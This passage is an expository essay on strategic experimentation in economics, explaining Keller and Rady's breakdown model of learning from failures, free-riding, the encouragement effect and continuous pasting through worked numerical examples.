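# Learning from failures: strategic experimentation when news arrives as breakdowns

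## What it means to learn about a technology from its failures

A firm that buys equipment often has to choose between a type whose running cost it knows and a newer type that will be cheaper to run if it proves reliable and more expensive if it does not. To learn the newer machine's failure rate, the firm has to run it and count the failures, and it pays for each one. If other firms run the same machine and their failures are public, it can also learn from those at no cost, so each firm has a reason to let the others try the machine first.

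Economists study such situations under the name of strategic experimentation. Their standard tool is the two-armed bandit, a decision problem named after the slot machine. A player repeatedly chooses between two levers, one with a known return and one with an unknown return. Each pull of the unknown lever brings a payoff and some information. Much of this literature deals with news that arrives as successes, such as a drug that cures a patient. Keller and Rady (2015), in *Breakdowns*, studied the opposite case, in which news arrives as failures, with lithium-ion batteries in passenger aircraft as their example. The set-up and notation below are theirs.

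### The set-up

Each of N users has one unit of activity per unit of time, and puts a share k of it on the risky option and the rest on the safe option. The safe option costs s per unit of time, and everyone knows s. The risky option costs nothing until it breaks down, and a breakdown costs h on average.

Breakdowns follow a Poisson process, the usual model for events that occur at random at a constant average rate. In any short time dt, the chance of a breakdown is the rate times dt, regardless of what happened earlier. The rate is λ1 if the risky option is bad and λ0 if it is good, with λ1 larger than λ0. A user who puts a share k of activity on the risky option faces a rate of kλ1 or kλ0.

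| Symbol | Meaning | Running example |
|---|---|---|
| N | number of users | 2 |
| k | one user's share of activity on the risky option | 0 to 1 |
| K | total use, the sum of all users' shares | 0 to 2 |
| λ1 | breakdown rate of a bad option | 1 |
| λ0 | breakdown rate of a good option | 0 |
| h | average cost of one breakdown | 8 |
| s | cost of the safe option per unit of time | 2 |
| r | discount rate | 1 |
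| p | probability that the risky option is bad | changes with the news |

The last column gives the values Keller and Rady used in their numerical illustrations. With λ1 = 1, a bad machine fails once per period of full use on average, but it still has an e^(−1), or 37%, chance of getting through such a period without failing. A period without a failure is therefore fairly weak evidence that the machine is good.

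The user faces a dilemma only if λ0h < s < λ1h. Under this condition, the user would run a machine known to be good but choose the safe option over one known to be bad. In the example, the expected costs per period are 0 for a good machine, 2 for the safe option and 8 for a bad machine.

The analysis depends on several further assumptions. The risky option has the same quality for everyone, so the machines are all good or all bad. Given that quality, breakdowns strike the users independently. The size of a loss carries no information, so a large loss is no more typical of a bad machine than a small one. One user's failure does not harm the others. All users see both the failures and the amount of use, since a month without accidents means little to someone who does not know how many machines were running. Because the users also start from the same belief, they hold the same p at every moment.

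Each user wants to minimise expected discounted cost, which Keller and Rady write as

E ∫ r e^(−rt) [(1 − k)s + kλ(p)h] dt, where λ(p) = pλ1 + (1 − p)λ0.

The term in brackets is the expected cost at one moment, and λ(p) is the breakdown rate that a user with belief p expects. The factor e^(−rt) discounts future costs. At r = 1, a cost one period away counts 37% as much as the same cost now. The r in front only sets the scale, so that a constant cost of s forever adds up to s.

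### How the belief moves

Suppose total use stays at K for a length of time t and nobody has a breakdown. The probability of that is e^(−λ1Kt) if the option is bad and e^(−λ0Kt) if it is good. By Bayes' rule, the new belief is

p e^(−λ1Kt) / [p e^(−λ1Kt) + (1 − p) e^(−λ0Kt)].

The odds of "bad", p/(1 − p), give a simpler expression. Dividing the probability of "bad" by the probability of "good" removes the denominator and leaves

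new odds = old odds × e^(−(λ1 − λ0)Kt).

Use and time affect learning only through their product, Kt, so two users who run the machine for half a period learn as much as one user who runs it for a whole period.

A breakdown makes the belief jump the other way. In a short stretch dt, its probability is λ1K dt if the option is bad and λ0K dt if it is good. K and dt cancel in Bayes' rule, so p jumps to λ1p/λ(p). The breakdown multiplies the odds of "bad" by λ1/λ0, however many machines were running. If λ0 is zero, a good machine never fails, so a breakdown is conclusive and p jumps to 1. If λ0 is positive, a breakdown is inconclusive and p stays below 1. For instance, if a good machine in the example failed at a rate of 0.1, a breakdown would raise p from 0.40 to about 0.87.

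Suppose two users in the running example start at p = 0.40 and both run the machine at full use for half a period. Their odds of "bad" begin at 2/3. If they see no failure, the odds shrink by the factor e^(−1) to about 0.245, which corresponds to a belief of about 0.20. One user alone would have reached only 0.29 in the same time. The chance of seeing no failure is about 75%. In the other 25% of cases, a machine fails and p goes to 1. Weighted by these chances, the two possible beliefs average 0.40 again, because nobody can expect in advance that evidence will shift their belief in a particular direction. Learning from breakdowns is distinctive in that beliefs are likely to improve slightly but have a small chance of worsening sharply.

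How pessimistic can a user be and still run the machine? A myopic user, who looks only at current cost, runs it as long as λ(p)h is below s. Setting the two equal and solving for p gives the myopic cutoff,

(s − λ0h) / ((λ1 − λ0)h),

which is 2/8 = 0.25 in the running example. At p = 0.40 the risky option has an expected cost of 3.2 per period against 2 for the safe one, so the myopic user declines it. A user who looks ahead may accept the extra 1.2. If the machine is good, it will save 2 in every later period; if it is bad, the user can go back to the safe option after the first failure. In this literature, experimentation means any use of the risky option while its quality is unknown. Above the myopic cutoff it is an investment, with the extra current cost as its price and information as its return.

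### Free-riding and encouragement

Everyone watching learns from a user's experiment, but only that user bears any loss from running the machine. *Strategic Experimentation* (Bolton and Harris, 1999) studies this problem when many players face the same two-armed bandit. In the model, the risky option's payoffs fluctuate continuously around an unknown average, so beliefs move up and down gradually. Bolton and Harris describe information as a public good and separate two effects that other players have on each player.

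Free-riding means experimenting less because you can learn from others' experiments without giving anything up yourself. In the running example, at p = 0.40, a unit of use yields 1.2 less than the safe option. Two users deciding together would split that loss, so they would want the experiment if the information were worth more than 0.6 to each. A user deciding alone would bear the whole loss, and would want the experiment only if the information were worth more than 1.2 to that user. If it is worth between 0.6 and 1.2 to each, the pair would like the experiment to happen, but neither wants to carry it out alone.

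The encouragement effect works in the opposite direction from free-riding. A user experiments at beliefs where a lone user would stop, because the result may lead others to experiment. Their experiments will inform the first user too, and acting now brings that information forward. In Bolton and Harris's terms, another player's experiment today is a substitute for one's own, but the prospect of another player's experiment tomorrow is a complement, because it makes experimenting today more worthwhile. Free-riding is the stronger effect in their equilibrium. The encouragement effect also depends on impatience. It disappears in *Undiscounted Bandit Games* (2019), where players do not discount the future, because a player's best choice no longer depends on the value of later play.

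These models use Markov perfect equilibrium to predict what users will do when each decides alone. A Markov strategy sets a user's share k for every belief p, regardless of how the users arrived at that belief. The strategies form a Markov perfect equilibrium if each is a best response to the others at every belief. Different users may follow different strategies, but each user must choose the same k whenever the belief is p, no matter how much of the testing the others have done. Users therefore can't threaten to stop testing in retaliation, as one might expect real firms to do.

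Hörner, Klein and Rady (2019), in *Overcoming Free-Riding in Bandit Games*, found that this restriction matters a great deal. They allowed users to respond to a defection by abandoning the risky option for good. In the Bolton–Harris setting, this threat is enough to restore fully efficient experimentation, provided that users can revise their decisions often. The threat is weaker where news arrives as a single conclusive success, because after a success everyone wants the risky option and nobody would carry out the punishment. Their results do not cover breakdowns, for which they could not solve the underlying equations in closed form, so it remains open how far threats would help there. People may not behave this way in any case. Hörner and colleagues mention a laboratory test of the conclusive-success setting by Hoelzemann and Klein, in which subjects took turns at the risky option, much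 as some of the Markov equilibria predict, instead of playing the efficient equilibrium.

### When news arrives as successes

Keller, Rady and Cripps (2005), in *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits*, built the simplest good-news model. A bad risky option never pays anything and a good one pays out at random times, so a single success proves that the option is good. Their examples were health authorities trying a new drug and oil companies drilling at an untouched site. Users grow more pessimistic as long as no success arrives, and eventually they give up. In the symmetric equilibrium, where all users follow the same strategy, they give up at exactly the same belief as a user with no neighbours. Suppose the numbers of the running example stood for gains, with successes worth 8 that arrive at rate 1 if the option is good and never if it is bad, against a safe income of 2. A lone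 user would then stop once the probability of "bad" had risen to 0.86. Two users who decided together would carry on to 0.90, but users who decided separately would stop at 0.86, whether there were two of them or twenty. If no success arrives, they supply at most about 1.8 periods of use in total from even odds, however many they are. There is no encouragement effect, because a pioneer who goes on past 0.86 can bring the others back only by having a success, and by then the pioneer already knows that the option is good and can learn nothing more from their experiments.

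That reasoning no longer holds if a bad option can also succeed occasionally. *Strategic experimentation with Poisson bandits* (Keller and Rady, 2010) analysed this case, in which good and bad options both have positive success rates and the good option's rate is higher. A success then makes everyone more optimistic but not certain. Both conditions for encouragement therefore hold, because a pioneer's success can bring the others back to experimenting, and the pioneer can still learn from their results. Keller and Rady proved that in every Markov perfect equilibrium of this model, at least one user continues experimenting at beliefs where a lone user would have stopped. Bolton and Harris had shown this only for the symmetric equilibrium of their model. Users still free-ride, and every equilibrium is inefficient. In the symmetric equilibrium, users give up sooner than they would if they decided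 together.

Keller and Rady obtained the breakdown model from their 2010 model by turning the lump-sum payoffs into lump-sum costs, and found that the results of the two models are not mirror images. They differ because of how users respond to the absence of news. Consider users who are just optimistic enough to continue with the risky option. Over the next instant, they will almost certainly receive no news. If they are waiting for a success, this makes them more pessimistic and they stop, whereas if they are watching for a breakdown, it makes them more optimistic and moves them further from the point at which they would stop.

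The two kinds of news therefore lead to different mistakes. Users who wait for successes may try a good option, have bad luck and abandon it. In the running example, where a good machine never fails, users who start running a good machine never have reason to stop, but they may be too pessimistic to start. In that case total use K is zero, no evidence arrives, and p does not change.

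## One user, or a group that decides together

Telling sensible refusals to start the risky option from mistaken ones requires a benchmark. Keller and Rady use the cooperative solution, the plan that minimises the users' average total cost. For a single user, this is the best plan available. Their Proposition 1 gives an exact formula for the solution when breakdowns are conclusive (λ0 = 0).

### Running until the first failure

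The group needs to compare only two plans. In one, all users run the machine at full use until the first failure anywhere, then all switch to the safe option for good. In the other, nobody ever uses the machine.

The group can rule out the other plans. After a failure, the users know that the machine is bad, and a bad machine costs more than the safe option, so they have no reason to use it again. Before a failure, they grow more optimistic as time passes, so if the machine was worth starting, it is worth continuing to run. Partial use does not help. The extra cost of running the machine and the information it yields both grow in proportion to total use K, so if one unit of use is worth its cost to the group, the next is too, up to the maximum of N.

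Now take the plan of running until the first failure. With probability 1 − p the machine is good and the users never pay anything. With probability p it is bad. Each of the N machines then fails at rate λ1, so the first failure among them arrives at rate Nλ1, at some random time τ. Nobody pays anything before τ. At τ one user loses h, which averages h/N per user, and from then on everyone pays s per period. In the units of the cost formula, where paying s forever counts as s, a single payment of h counts as rh. Seen from the start, the cost per user of a bad machine is therefore

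e^(−rτ) (rh/N + s).

Since τ is random, the discount factor has to be averaged over all the times at which the first failure might come:

∫ Nλ1 e^(−Nλ1t) e^(−rt) dt = Nλ1 / (r + Nλ1).

Multiplying the two together, and then by the probability p that the machine is bad, gives the expected cost per user:

p (rh + Ns)λ1 / (r + Nλ1).

Never starting costs s. The group should start if the expected cost of running is below s, and setting the two equal gives the cutoff,

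(r + Nλ1)s / ((rh + Ns)λ1).

In the running example, the expected cost is 5p for a lone user, 4p for each of two users and about 2.55p for each of ten. The safe option costs 2, so the cutoffs are 0.40, 0.50 and 0.79, all above the myopic cutoff of 0.25. At p = 0.40, a lone user is indifferent, but two users who decide together should go ahead because their expected cost is 1.6 each, less than the safe option's 2.

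### Why a larger group should accept a worse outlook

Compared with the safe option, a good machine saves each user 2 per period forever, whatever the size of the group. A bad machine costs each user an extra λ1h − s, or 6 per period, but only until the first failure, which comes sooner when there are more users. After discounting, the time before that failure has a weight of r/(r + Nλ1), which is one half for one user, one third for two and one eleventh for ten.

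| Users | Average time to first failure, if bad | Extra cost per user, if bad | Saving per user, if good | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3.00 | 2 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2.00 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 1.00 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.55 | 2 | 0.79 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 2 | 0.97 |

A bad machine fails after one unit of use on average, which shows that it is bad. The group bears the loss from one failure, however many users share that use. With ten users, each bears on average a tenth of the loss that a single user would, but still gets the full saving if the machine is good.

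The pattern is simplest in terms of the odds of "bad". At the cutoff these equal

s(r + Nλ1) / (r(λ1h − s)),

which is (N + 1)/3 in the running example. Each additional user raises the acceptable odds by one third. The formula depends on N and r only through the ratio N/r, so a group of ten has the same cutoff as a lone user whose discount rate is a tenth as high.

Ten users with a belief just below 0.79 are right to start the trial, even though they expect it to end in a failure nearly four times out of five. Most such trials would fail, but that would not mean the groups had been reckless.

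The high cutoffs for large groups depend on everyone seeing the first failure and stopping at once. Suppose nine of the ten users carried on for another tenth of a period before they heard the news. If the machine was bad, they would suffer 0.9 further failures on average, nearly doubling the number of losses. The calculation also leaves out harm to people outside the group, and it assumes that users decide together. Users who decide separately have lower cutoffs.

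### What the right to stop is worth

Keller and Rady also write the expected cost as the difference between two terms:

λ1hp − [Nλ1 / (r + Nλ1)] (λ1h − s)p.

The first term is the expected cost of committing permanently to the risky option, which is 8p in the running example. The second term is the option value, the amount that users save because they can switch to the safe option after a failure. It is 3p for a lone user, 4p for each of two users and about 5.45p for each of ten. At p = 0.40, a lone user's expected cost would be 3.2 under a permanent commitment. Being able to stop lowers it by 1.2 to 2, the same as the cost of the safe option.

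A user who had to commit for good would accept the machine only if 8p were below 2, which means a belief p below 0.25. This is also the myopic cutoff, even though the committed user considers the whole future. Such a user cannot act on anything learned along the way, so the information has no value and the decision depends only on average running costs. The right to stop raises the cutoff from 0.25 to 0.40 for a single user and to 0.79 for a group of ten, because the group learns sooner when to use that right.

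### When a failure costs ten times as much

The cutoff falls as h, the loss from a failure, grows. If h is 80 instead of 8 and everything else in the example stays the same, the cutoff drops from 0.40 to about 0.05 for a lone user, from 0.50 to 0.07 for two users and from 0.79 to 0.22 for ten. When h is 80, a group would need 38 members to accept the even odds that two users accept when h is 8.

The right to stop becomes more valuable when failures cost more. For the lone user it is now worth 39p instead of 3p, but the cost of committing has risen by more, from 8p to 80p. Stopping can limit the users to a single failure, but it can't prevent the first, because they only learn that the machine is bad when it fails.

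There is also a limit to how much the right to stop can raise the users' tolerance. At h = 80 the myopic cutoff is 0.025, so the lone user's cutoff of 0.05 is about twice as high. As h grows further, both cutoffs shrink towards zero, and the ratio of the users' cutoff to the myopic one approaches (r + Nλ1)/r, which is 2 for a lone user, 3 for two users and 11 for ten. A lone user facing a very expensive failure should therefore run the machine only when almost certain that it is good, even with the option to stop after the first accident.

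### The corner in the cost curve

The value function gives the lowest expected cost the users can achieve at each belief. For a lone user in the running example, it rises in a straight line from 0 at p = 0 to 2 at p = 0.40, then stays at 2. The corner in its graph at p = 0.40 is called a kink.

The corner arises because the user makes a real decision only once, at the start. If the user runs the machine and nothing happens, the belief moves down, away from 0.40. If the machine fails, the belief goes to 1 and the user stops. In neither case does the belief return to the cutoff. The user therefore chooses between running the machine until it fails, which costs 5p, and stopping at once, which costs 2. The graphs of these costs are straight lines that cross at 0.40. Because the user picks the cheaper option, the graph of the user's cost rises along 5p up to the crossing and is flat at 2 after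 it.

The corner makes information especially useful near the cutoff. At p = 0.40, a lone user's expected cost is 2 with either plan. Suppose a free test would move the belief to 0.30 or 0.50 with equal probability. At 0.30 the user would run the machine at an expected cost of 1.5, and at 0.50 the user would choose the safe option at a cost of 2. The average cost is 1.75, so the test is worth 0.25.

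Keller and Rady give a more exact argument, which compares the benefit of a brief experiment with its cost. The cost is c(p) = λ1hp − s, the extra expense of running the machine at this moment. A group shares it, so each user's part is c(p)/N. The benefit has two components. If no failure occurs, the belief slides down a little and the expected future cost, u(p), falls with it. If a failure does occur, the future cost jumps up to s. Together they give

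b(p) = [λ1p(1 − p)u′(p) − λ1p(s − u(p))] / r,

where u′(p) is the slope of the value function. It is optimal to run the machine at beliefs where b(p) is at least c(p)/N.

Above the cutoff, a very brief experiment has no benefit because neither result changes what the users do. If the machine fails, they choose the safe option, as they would have done anyway. If it does not fail, they become slightly more optimistic, but not enough to go on. At the cutoff, however, the benefit must be positive because it has to cover a positive cost. For the lone user, c(0.40) is 1.2, so the benefit must jump from 0 to 1.2 at that point.

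The failure term cannot produce this change, because it depends on the gap s − u(p), which shrinks smoothly to zero as p approaches the cutoff. The change must therefore come from the slope of u. With u(p) = s, the condition b = c becomes 0.4 × 0.6 × u′ = 1.2, so the slope just below the cutoff is 5. Just above the cutoff, the users' cost is s whatever the belief, so the slope is 0. The same calculation for two users at 0.50 gives a slope of 4, which matches their expected cost of 4p.

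### Why the usual rule fails

Researchers usually find cutoffs like this with smooth pasting, a rule that the two pieces of a value function meet with equal slope. Keller and Rady trace its first formulation to a 1958 paper by Mikhalevich on statistical testing, and economists have used it widely since Samuelson's 1965 work on warrant pricing. The rule does not hold here because the slopes on the two sides of the cutoff are 5 and 0.

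The rule works when users' beliefs drift to the cutoff while they are still experimenting, as happens when they wait for successes. These users could stop slightly earlier or later, and at the best stopping point a very small change in timing makes almost no difference to the result. Equal slopes express this condition. Users who watch for breakdowns have no such choice of timing, because their beliefs move away from the stopping region as long as no breakdown occurs.

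Whether smooth pasting holds depends on which way the belief moves while no news arrives, so bad news alone is not enough to break it. Keller and Rady mention a model by Décamps and Mariotti (2004) in which two firms consider an irreversible investment and a public signal may reveal that the investment is bad. Each firm waits until it is optimistic enough to invest and then stops learning. While no signal arrives, its belief moves toward that point, so smooth pasting still holds.

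Statisticians encountered the rule's failure before economists did. *Sequential Testing Problems for Poisson Processes* (Peskir and Shiryaev, 2000) studies an observer who watches random events to decide whether they arrive at a high or a low rate. Watching costs 1 per unit of time, and each type of error carries a penalty. The observer's belief that the rate is high moves just as p does, and the observer should keep watching while it stays between two thresholds. For example, with rates of 1 and 5 and a penalty of 2 for either error, the observer should accept the low rate when the belief falls to about 0.22 and the high rate when it reaches about 0.70.

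The belief slides down to the lower threshold, where the slopes match. It crosses the upper threshold only by jumping, and an observer who started at exactly 0.70 would slide back into the range where it is worth continuing to watch. At the upper threshold, which corresponds to Keller and Rady's cutoff, the value function is continuous but has a kink. The summary of an earlier version, *Solution of the Bayesian Sequential Testing Problem for a Poisson Process* (Peskir and Shiryaev, 1998), described the use of continuity in place of equal slopes as an "unexpected novelty".

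Keller and Rady credit the testing problem as the first example of the slopes failing to match, though researchers working on option prices found the same failure at around the same time. Alili and Kyprianou (2005), in *Some remarks on first passage of Levy processes, the American put*, reviewed that work and found the condition for matching slopes in one standard case, the right to sell a share at a fixed price at any time. If the share price can jump, the slopes match if and only if a price that starts at the boundary is certain to enter the stopping region at once. They conjectured that this condition would be a rule of thumb for other stopping problems, and the breakdown model is consistent with it.

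Without smooth pasting, continuity alone determines the cutoff. Suppose a lone user ran the machine up to a belief of 0.50. The expected cost would rise to 2.5 at the cutoff and drop to 2 just above it, so the user would incur a higher expected cost than necessary between 0.40 and 0.50. With a cutoff of 0.30, the expected cost would be 1.5 at the cutoff and jump to 2 just above it, so the user would miss a plan with a lower expected cost. The jump disappears only when the cutoff is 0.40. Keller and Rady call this principle continuous pasting.

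A modeller who imposed smooth pasting out of habit would get the wrong cutoff. Setting u = s and u′ = 0 at the cutoff makes the benefit b(p) zero there, so the condition that benefit equals cost requires c(p) = 0. That holds only at the myopic cutoff, which is 0.25 in the running example, whatever the number of users or the discount rate. The modeller would conclude that looking ahead makes no difference and that ten users who pool their decisions should use the same cutoff as one. At p = 0.50 the ten would stay with the safe option at a cost of 2 each, when running the machine would cost them about 1.27.

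The mistake shows up if the modeller works out the whole cost curve. For a lone user, the solution that meets the flat line smoothly at 0.25 is 5p + (1 − p)²/(3p). At p = 0.10 it gives a cost of 3.2, four times the expected cost of running the machine forever. As p approaches zero and the machine becomes almost certainly good, this supposed minimum cost grows without limit, although the true cost falls to zero.

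## Several users who watch one another and decide alone

At a belief of 0.45, two users in the running example should both run the machine, because 0.45 is below their cooperative cutoff of 0.50. If each decides alone, a user who runs the machine bears the whole extra cost c(p) = λ1hp − s, which is 1.6 per period at this belief, while the other user gets the information free. Whether running the machine is worth this cost depends on how much the other user is testing now and how much that user will test later if nothing fails.

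### What a user gains from one more unit of use

The standard tool for such decisions is the Bellman equation, which splits the cost of the best plan into the cost over the next instant and the expected cost of continuing optimally from the resulting belief.

Take a user who puts a share k on the risky option while all the others together use it at a level M. Over a short stretch dt, the user expects to pay r[s + kc(p)]dt. With probability (k + M)λ1p dt, someone has a failure and the user's future cost jumps from u(p) to s. Otherwise the belief falls by (k + M)λ1p(1 − p)dt and the future cost falls with it. Keller and colleagues worked through these steps for successes, and Keller and Rady use the same argument for breakdowns. After discounting and cancelling, it leaves

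u(p) = s − M b(p) + min k[c(p) − b(p)],

where the minimum is over shares k between 0 and 1, and b(p) is the learning benefit from the cooperative problem, worked out with this user's own cost curve. The term M b(p) is the value of what the user learns from the others at no charge. The last term contains the user's own decision. If c(p) is larger than b(p), the best share is zero, and if it is smaller, the best share is one. If the two are equal, every share is equally good.

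A group compares b(p) with each member's share of the extra cost, c(p)/N, but a user who decides alone compares b(p) with the full extra cost, c(p).

The benefit depends on what the others do. A lone user who runs the machine until it fails has an expected cost of 5p, which gives a benefit of 3p in the formula for b(p). If two users both run the machine, each has an expected cost of 4p, and the benefit of a user's own contribution drops to 2p because the other user would probably find out soon anyway. The extra cost is 8p − 2 in both cases, which equals 3p at p = 0.40, the lone user's cutoff, and 2p at p = 1/3. Above 1/3, a user whose neighbour is running the machine at full use would rather watch.

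For N users, the same comparison gives the highest belief at which everyone is willing to run the machine at full use alongside everyone else:

p† = (r + Nλ1)s / ([rh + s + (N − 1)λ1h]λ1).

### Full use, partial use and none

Keller and Rady state in Proposition 2 that the game with conclusive breakdowns has exactly one symmetric Markov perfect equilibrium. In it, all users run the machine at full use up to the belief p†, divide their activity between the two options from p† up to a higher belief p̃, and stay with the safe option above p̃. The game also has equilibria in which users take unequal roles.

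Partial use arises in the middle range because neither full use by both users nor no use at all is stable. At p = 0.40, if both users ran the machine at full use, each would gain 0.8 from their own contribution and lose 1.2 by making it, so each would want to stop. If neither ran it, each would want to start, because a short stretch without a failure would shift beliefs enough for the other to join in. To behave alike, the users must therefore choose a share that makes b(p) equal to c(p).

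When the two are equal, the Bellman equation reduces to u(p) = s − M c(p). The others' total use is then M = (s − u(p))/c(p), and since there are N − 1 of them, each one's share is

k(p) = (s − u(p)) / ((N − 1)c(p)).

No user has a reason to prefer this share to any other. It is the amount of use that, when all users choose it, leaves each of them indifferent about how much to use.

To find the cost u(p), Keller and Rady treat b(p) = c(p) as a differential equation. In the running example its solutions are

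8 + (1 − p)(C + 2 ln[(1 − p)/p]),

and the constant C follows from the requirement that the curve join the cooperative cost at p†. For two users, p† is 1/3 and the cost there is 4/3, which gives

W(p) = 10p − 2 − 2(1 − p) ln[2p/(1 − p)].

This curve reaches 2, the cost of the safe option, at p̃ ≈ 0.456. At p = 0.40 it equals 2 − 1.2 ln(4/3), or about 1.655. Each user therefore saves 0.345 compared with the safe option, and dividing this by c(0.40) = 1.2 gives a share of 0.288. So a firm with 100 machines would run about 29 of the new type, while under the efficient plan it would run all 100.

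| Belief p | Each user's share | Cost per user | Cost if they decided together | Cost for a lone user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 100% | 1.200 | 1.200 | 1.500 |
| 0.35 | 75% | 1.404 | 1.400 | 1.750 |
| 0.40 | 29% | 1.655 | 1.600 | 2.000 |
| 0.45 | 3% | 1.958 | 1.800 | 2.000 |
| 0.48 | 0% | 2.000 | 1.920 | 2.000 |

The cost curve still has a corner at 0.456, the belief where use begins. Its slope drops there from about 6.7 to 0, for the same reason as in the cooperative problem.

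### How much free-riding costs

When the belief is between 0.456 and 0.50, free-riding prevents a trial that both users would want if they decided together. At 0.48, each pays 2 for the safe option, although a joint trial would cost each 1.92. Neither uses the machine, so the belief stays at 0.48.

Between 0.333 and 0.456, users start slowly and increase their share as the belief falls toward 0.333, which it does while no failures occur. From a belief of 0.40, two users without failures take 0.28 of a period to reach 0.333, where both switch to full use. They would take 0.14 of a period if both used it fully from the beginning. From 0.45, the times are 1.29 periods and 0.25, and the delay grows without limit as the starting belief approaches 0.456.

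In this range, free-riding slows the users down but does not change their final choice. The trial goes on until something fails, so they eventually identify a bad machine and never give up a good one. That is why the cost at 0.40 is only 0.055 above the efficient level, even though each user's share is less than a third of what it should be.

Total testing can nevertheless fall below what one user would do with nobody to watch. At a belief of 0.39, a lone user runs the machine at full use, a total of 1, while two users run it at 36% each, a total of 0.71. Two users test less in total than one at all beliefs between about 0.37 and 0.40. The pair learns more slowly in this range than the lone user, but each member has a lower expected cost because each pays for only part of the testing and expects help later.

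### Why anyone starts above 0.40

A lone user refuses the machine at any belief above 0.40, but two users who watch each other start using it at beliefs up to 0.456, a difference called the encouragement effect.

Suppose one user starts running the machine alone when the belief is 0.42, and the other joins once the belief has fallen to 0.333. The pioneer's expected cost is 1.90, which is better than the safe option's 2. If the other user never joined, the same trial would have an expected cost of 2.10, and the pioneer would choose the safe option. The prospect of being joined after a good start lowers the pioneer's expected cost by 0.20, which is enough to make the trial worthwhile.

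Keller and Rady prove that equilibrium use must extend beyond the lone user's cutoff of 0.40. Suppose it stopped there. The benefit of a trial at that point would have to equal 1.2, as it does for the lone user, so the two cost curves would meet with the same slope. The lone user's cost is a straight line, while the equilibrium cost in the partial-use range is convex (it curves upwards). Just below 0.40, the equilibrium cost would therefore lie above the straight line, and users with neighbours would be worse off than a lone user. This is impossible because any user can ignore the neighbours and act alone.

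The effect has a limit, no matter how many users there are. In the running example, Keller and Rady's formulas put the upper threshold at the point where the odds of "bad", o, satisfy 3o − 2 = ln[3No/(N + 1)]. Solving this for larger groups gives the following figures.

| Users | Full use up to | Some use up to | Efficient cutoff | Total use at p = 0.40 | Efficient total at p = 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
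| 2 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 2 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 5 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 10 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 0.51 | 0.97 | 0.69 | 100 |

As the group grows, the efficient cutoff approaches 1, while the threshold for some use never rises above 0.512. Extra users speed up the learning that follows a pioneer's good start, but at most they make it immediate, and the pioneer's own extra cost stays at c(p). The range of full use shrinks towards the myopic cutoff of 0.25. At p = 0.40, a hundred users together do hardly more testing than two, and less than 70% of what a single machine-owner could do alone.

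Free-riding therefore grows much faster with the number of users than encouragement does. At a belief of 0.60, ten users deciding together would run the trial, but ten or even a hundred deciding separately would not start it.

### Silence as encouragement

The encouragement effect occurs when breakdowns are conclusive, but not when successes are. A conclusive success would bring the other users back, but it would also leave the pioneer with nothing to learn from them. When news arrives as breakdowns, the pioneer hopes for a stretch without one. Such a stretch makes all the users more optimistic without making them certain, so it draws the others in while there is still something to find out. In Keller and Rady's words, the absence of bad news "represents inconclusive good news". Their breakdown model thus behaves like their earlier model of inconclusive successes, where encouragement also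 occurs.

The same difference affects the pace of testing. Users who wait for successes become more pessimistic as they go on, and in the symmetric equilibrium they cut back so fast that they never reach the belief at which they would stop. Users who watch for breakdowns start by testing a little and then test more. Free-riding draws out the end of a trial for the first group, who test less than they should before they lose interest, while for the second group it delays or prevents the start.

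Keller and Rady apply the encouragement result to aircraft makers, and suggest that makers who can learn from one another would try a new battery earlier than a maker on its own. In the model, beliefs change only when somebody uses the risky option, so trying the battery earlier means starting at a more pessimistic belief. The makers would still try it later than if they coordinated, or not at all.

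Impatience is necessary for the contrast between good and bad news. With a discount rate of 0.1 instead of 1, the lone user's cutoff in the running example is 0.79, two users who decide separately start below 0.81, and the efficient cutoff is 0.88. The encouragement gap shrinks from 0.056 to about 0.026, since a patient user is already willing to test at most beliefs and has less need of a second user. In *Undiscounted Bandit Games*, where users do not discount at all, both the gap and the difference between the two kinds of news disappear. Each user's equilibrium share depends on the average saving that full information would bring over the safe option, divided by the current extra cost of the risky option. This ratio is 2(1 − p)/(8p − 2) in the running example, and it does not depend on how news arrives. But that model also gives users a small flow of background information even when nobody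 experiments, so they always learn the truth eventually, and they differ from Keller and Rady's users in more than patience.

### When a little free information does harm

Free information can never harm a lone user, who can ignore it, but a small amount of it raises both users' costs when two users are in the partial-use range.

Suppose the belief is 0.40 and an outside test will move it to 0.35 or 0.45 with equal probability. Each user's expected cost is 1.655 without the test. With the test, it becomes either 1.404 or 1.958, which averages 1.681. Both users would therefore turn down the free test if they could.

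The reason is that, in equilibrium, both options have the same expected cost to a user throughout this range, so better information does not improve the user's own choice. All of the user's saving relative to the safe option comes from the other user's testing, and the test result changes how much the other user does. After the favourable result, the other user's share rises from 29% to 75%, which raises the saving by 0.25. After the unfavourable one, it falls to 3%, which lowers the saving by 0.30. At 0.45 the machine is still more likely to be good than bad, but the users have almost stopped testing it.

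A more informative test would help the users. If it moved their belief to 0.30 or 0.50, the average cost would be 1.60, below the 1.655 they expect without the test. The harm comes from signals too weak to move the users' belief out of the range where they leave the testing to each other. Keller and Rady show that the same harm arises when breakdowns are inconclusive but highly informative. Small pieces of information are never harmful in the symmetric equilibrium with conclusive successes.

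Users can dislike the small free test and still gain from watching a neighbour's trial, because the trial delivers a different kind of information. Suppose an outsider runs the machine, at no cost to the two users, for long enough that the belief falls from 0.40 to 0.35 if nothing fails. With a probability of 92% nothing fails, and the users continue from 0.35 at a cost of 1.404. With a probability of 8% the machine fails, the belief rises to 1 and their cost is 2. Their average cost is 1.450, a saving of about 0.2.

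Both tests have the same favourable result but differ in what bad news means. Bad news from the small test makes users slow down on a machine that may well be good. A failure occurs only if the machine is bad, so users lose nothing by stopping after one. Keller and Rady show that this holds for a watched trial of any length. A straight line from the equilibrium cost after a failure-free trial to the cost of 2 at p = 1 lies below the equilibrium cost curve. Users therefore always benefit from seeing someone else's machine run longer without failure, but they may not benefit from a mildly informative expert opinion.

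### If users could threaten one another

All these figures assume Markov strategies, which rule out threats to punish a neighbour who does no testing. Hörner and colleagues allowed such threats in games where news takes the form of gradual payoffs, successes or both. They divided time into rounds and studied what happens as the rounds become shorter.

Their equilibria alternate between two modes. In the normal mode, all users run the risky option over as wide a range of beliefs as possible. If anyone doesn't, they all move to a punishment mode, in which nobody runs it unless they are almost certain that it is good. A public random draw determines when they return to normal. A user who shirks for one round saves the extra cost of that round but loses the benefit of the others' future tests.

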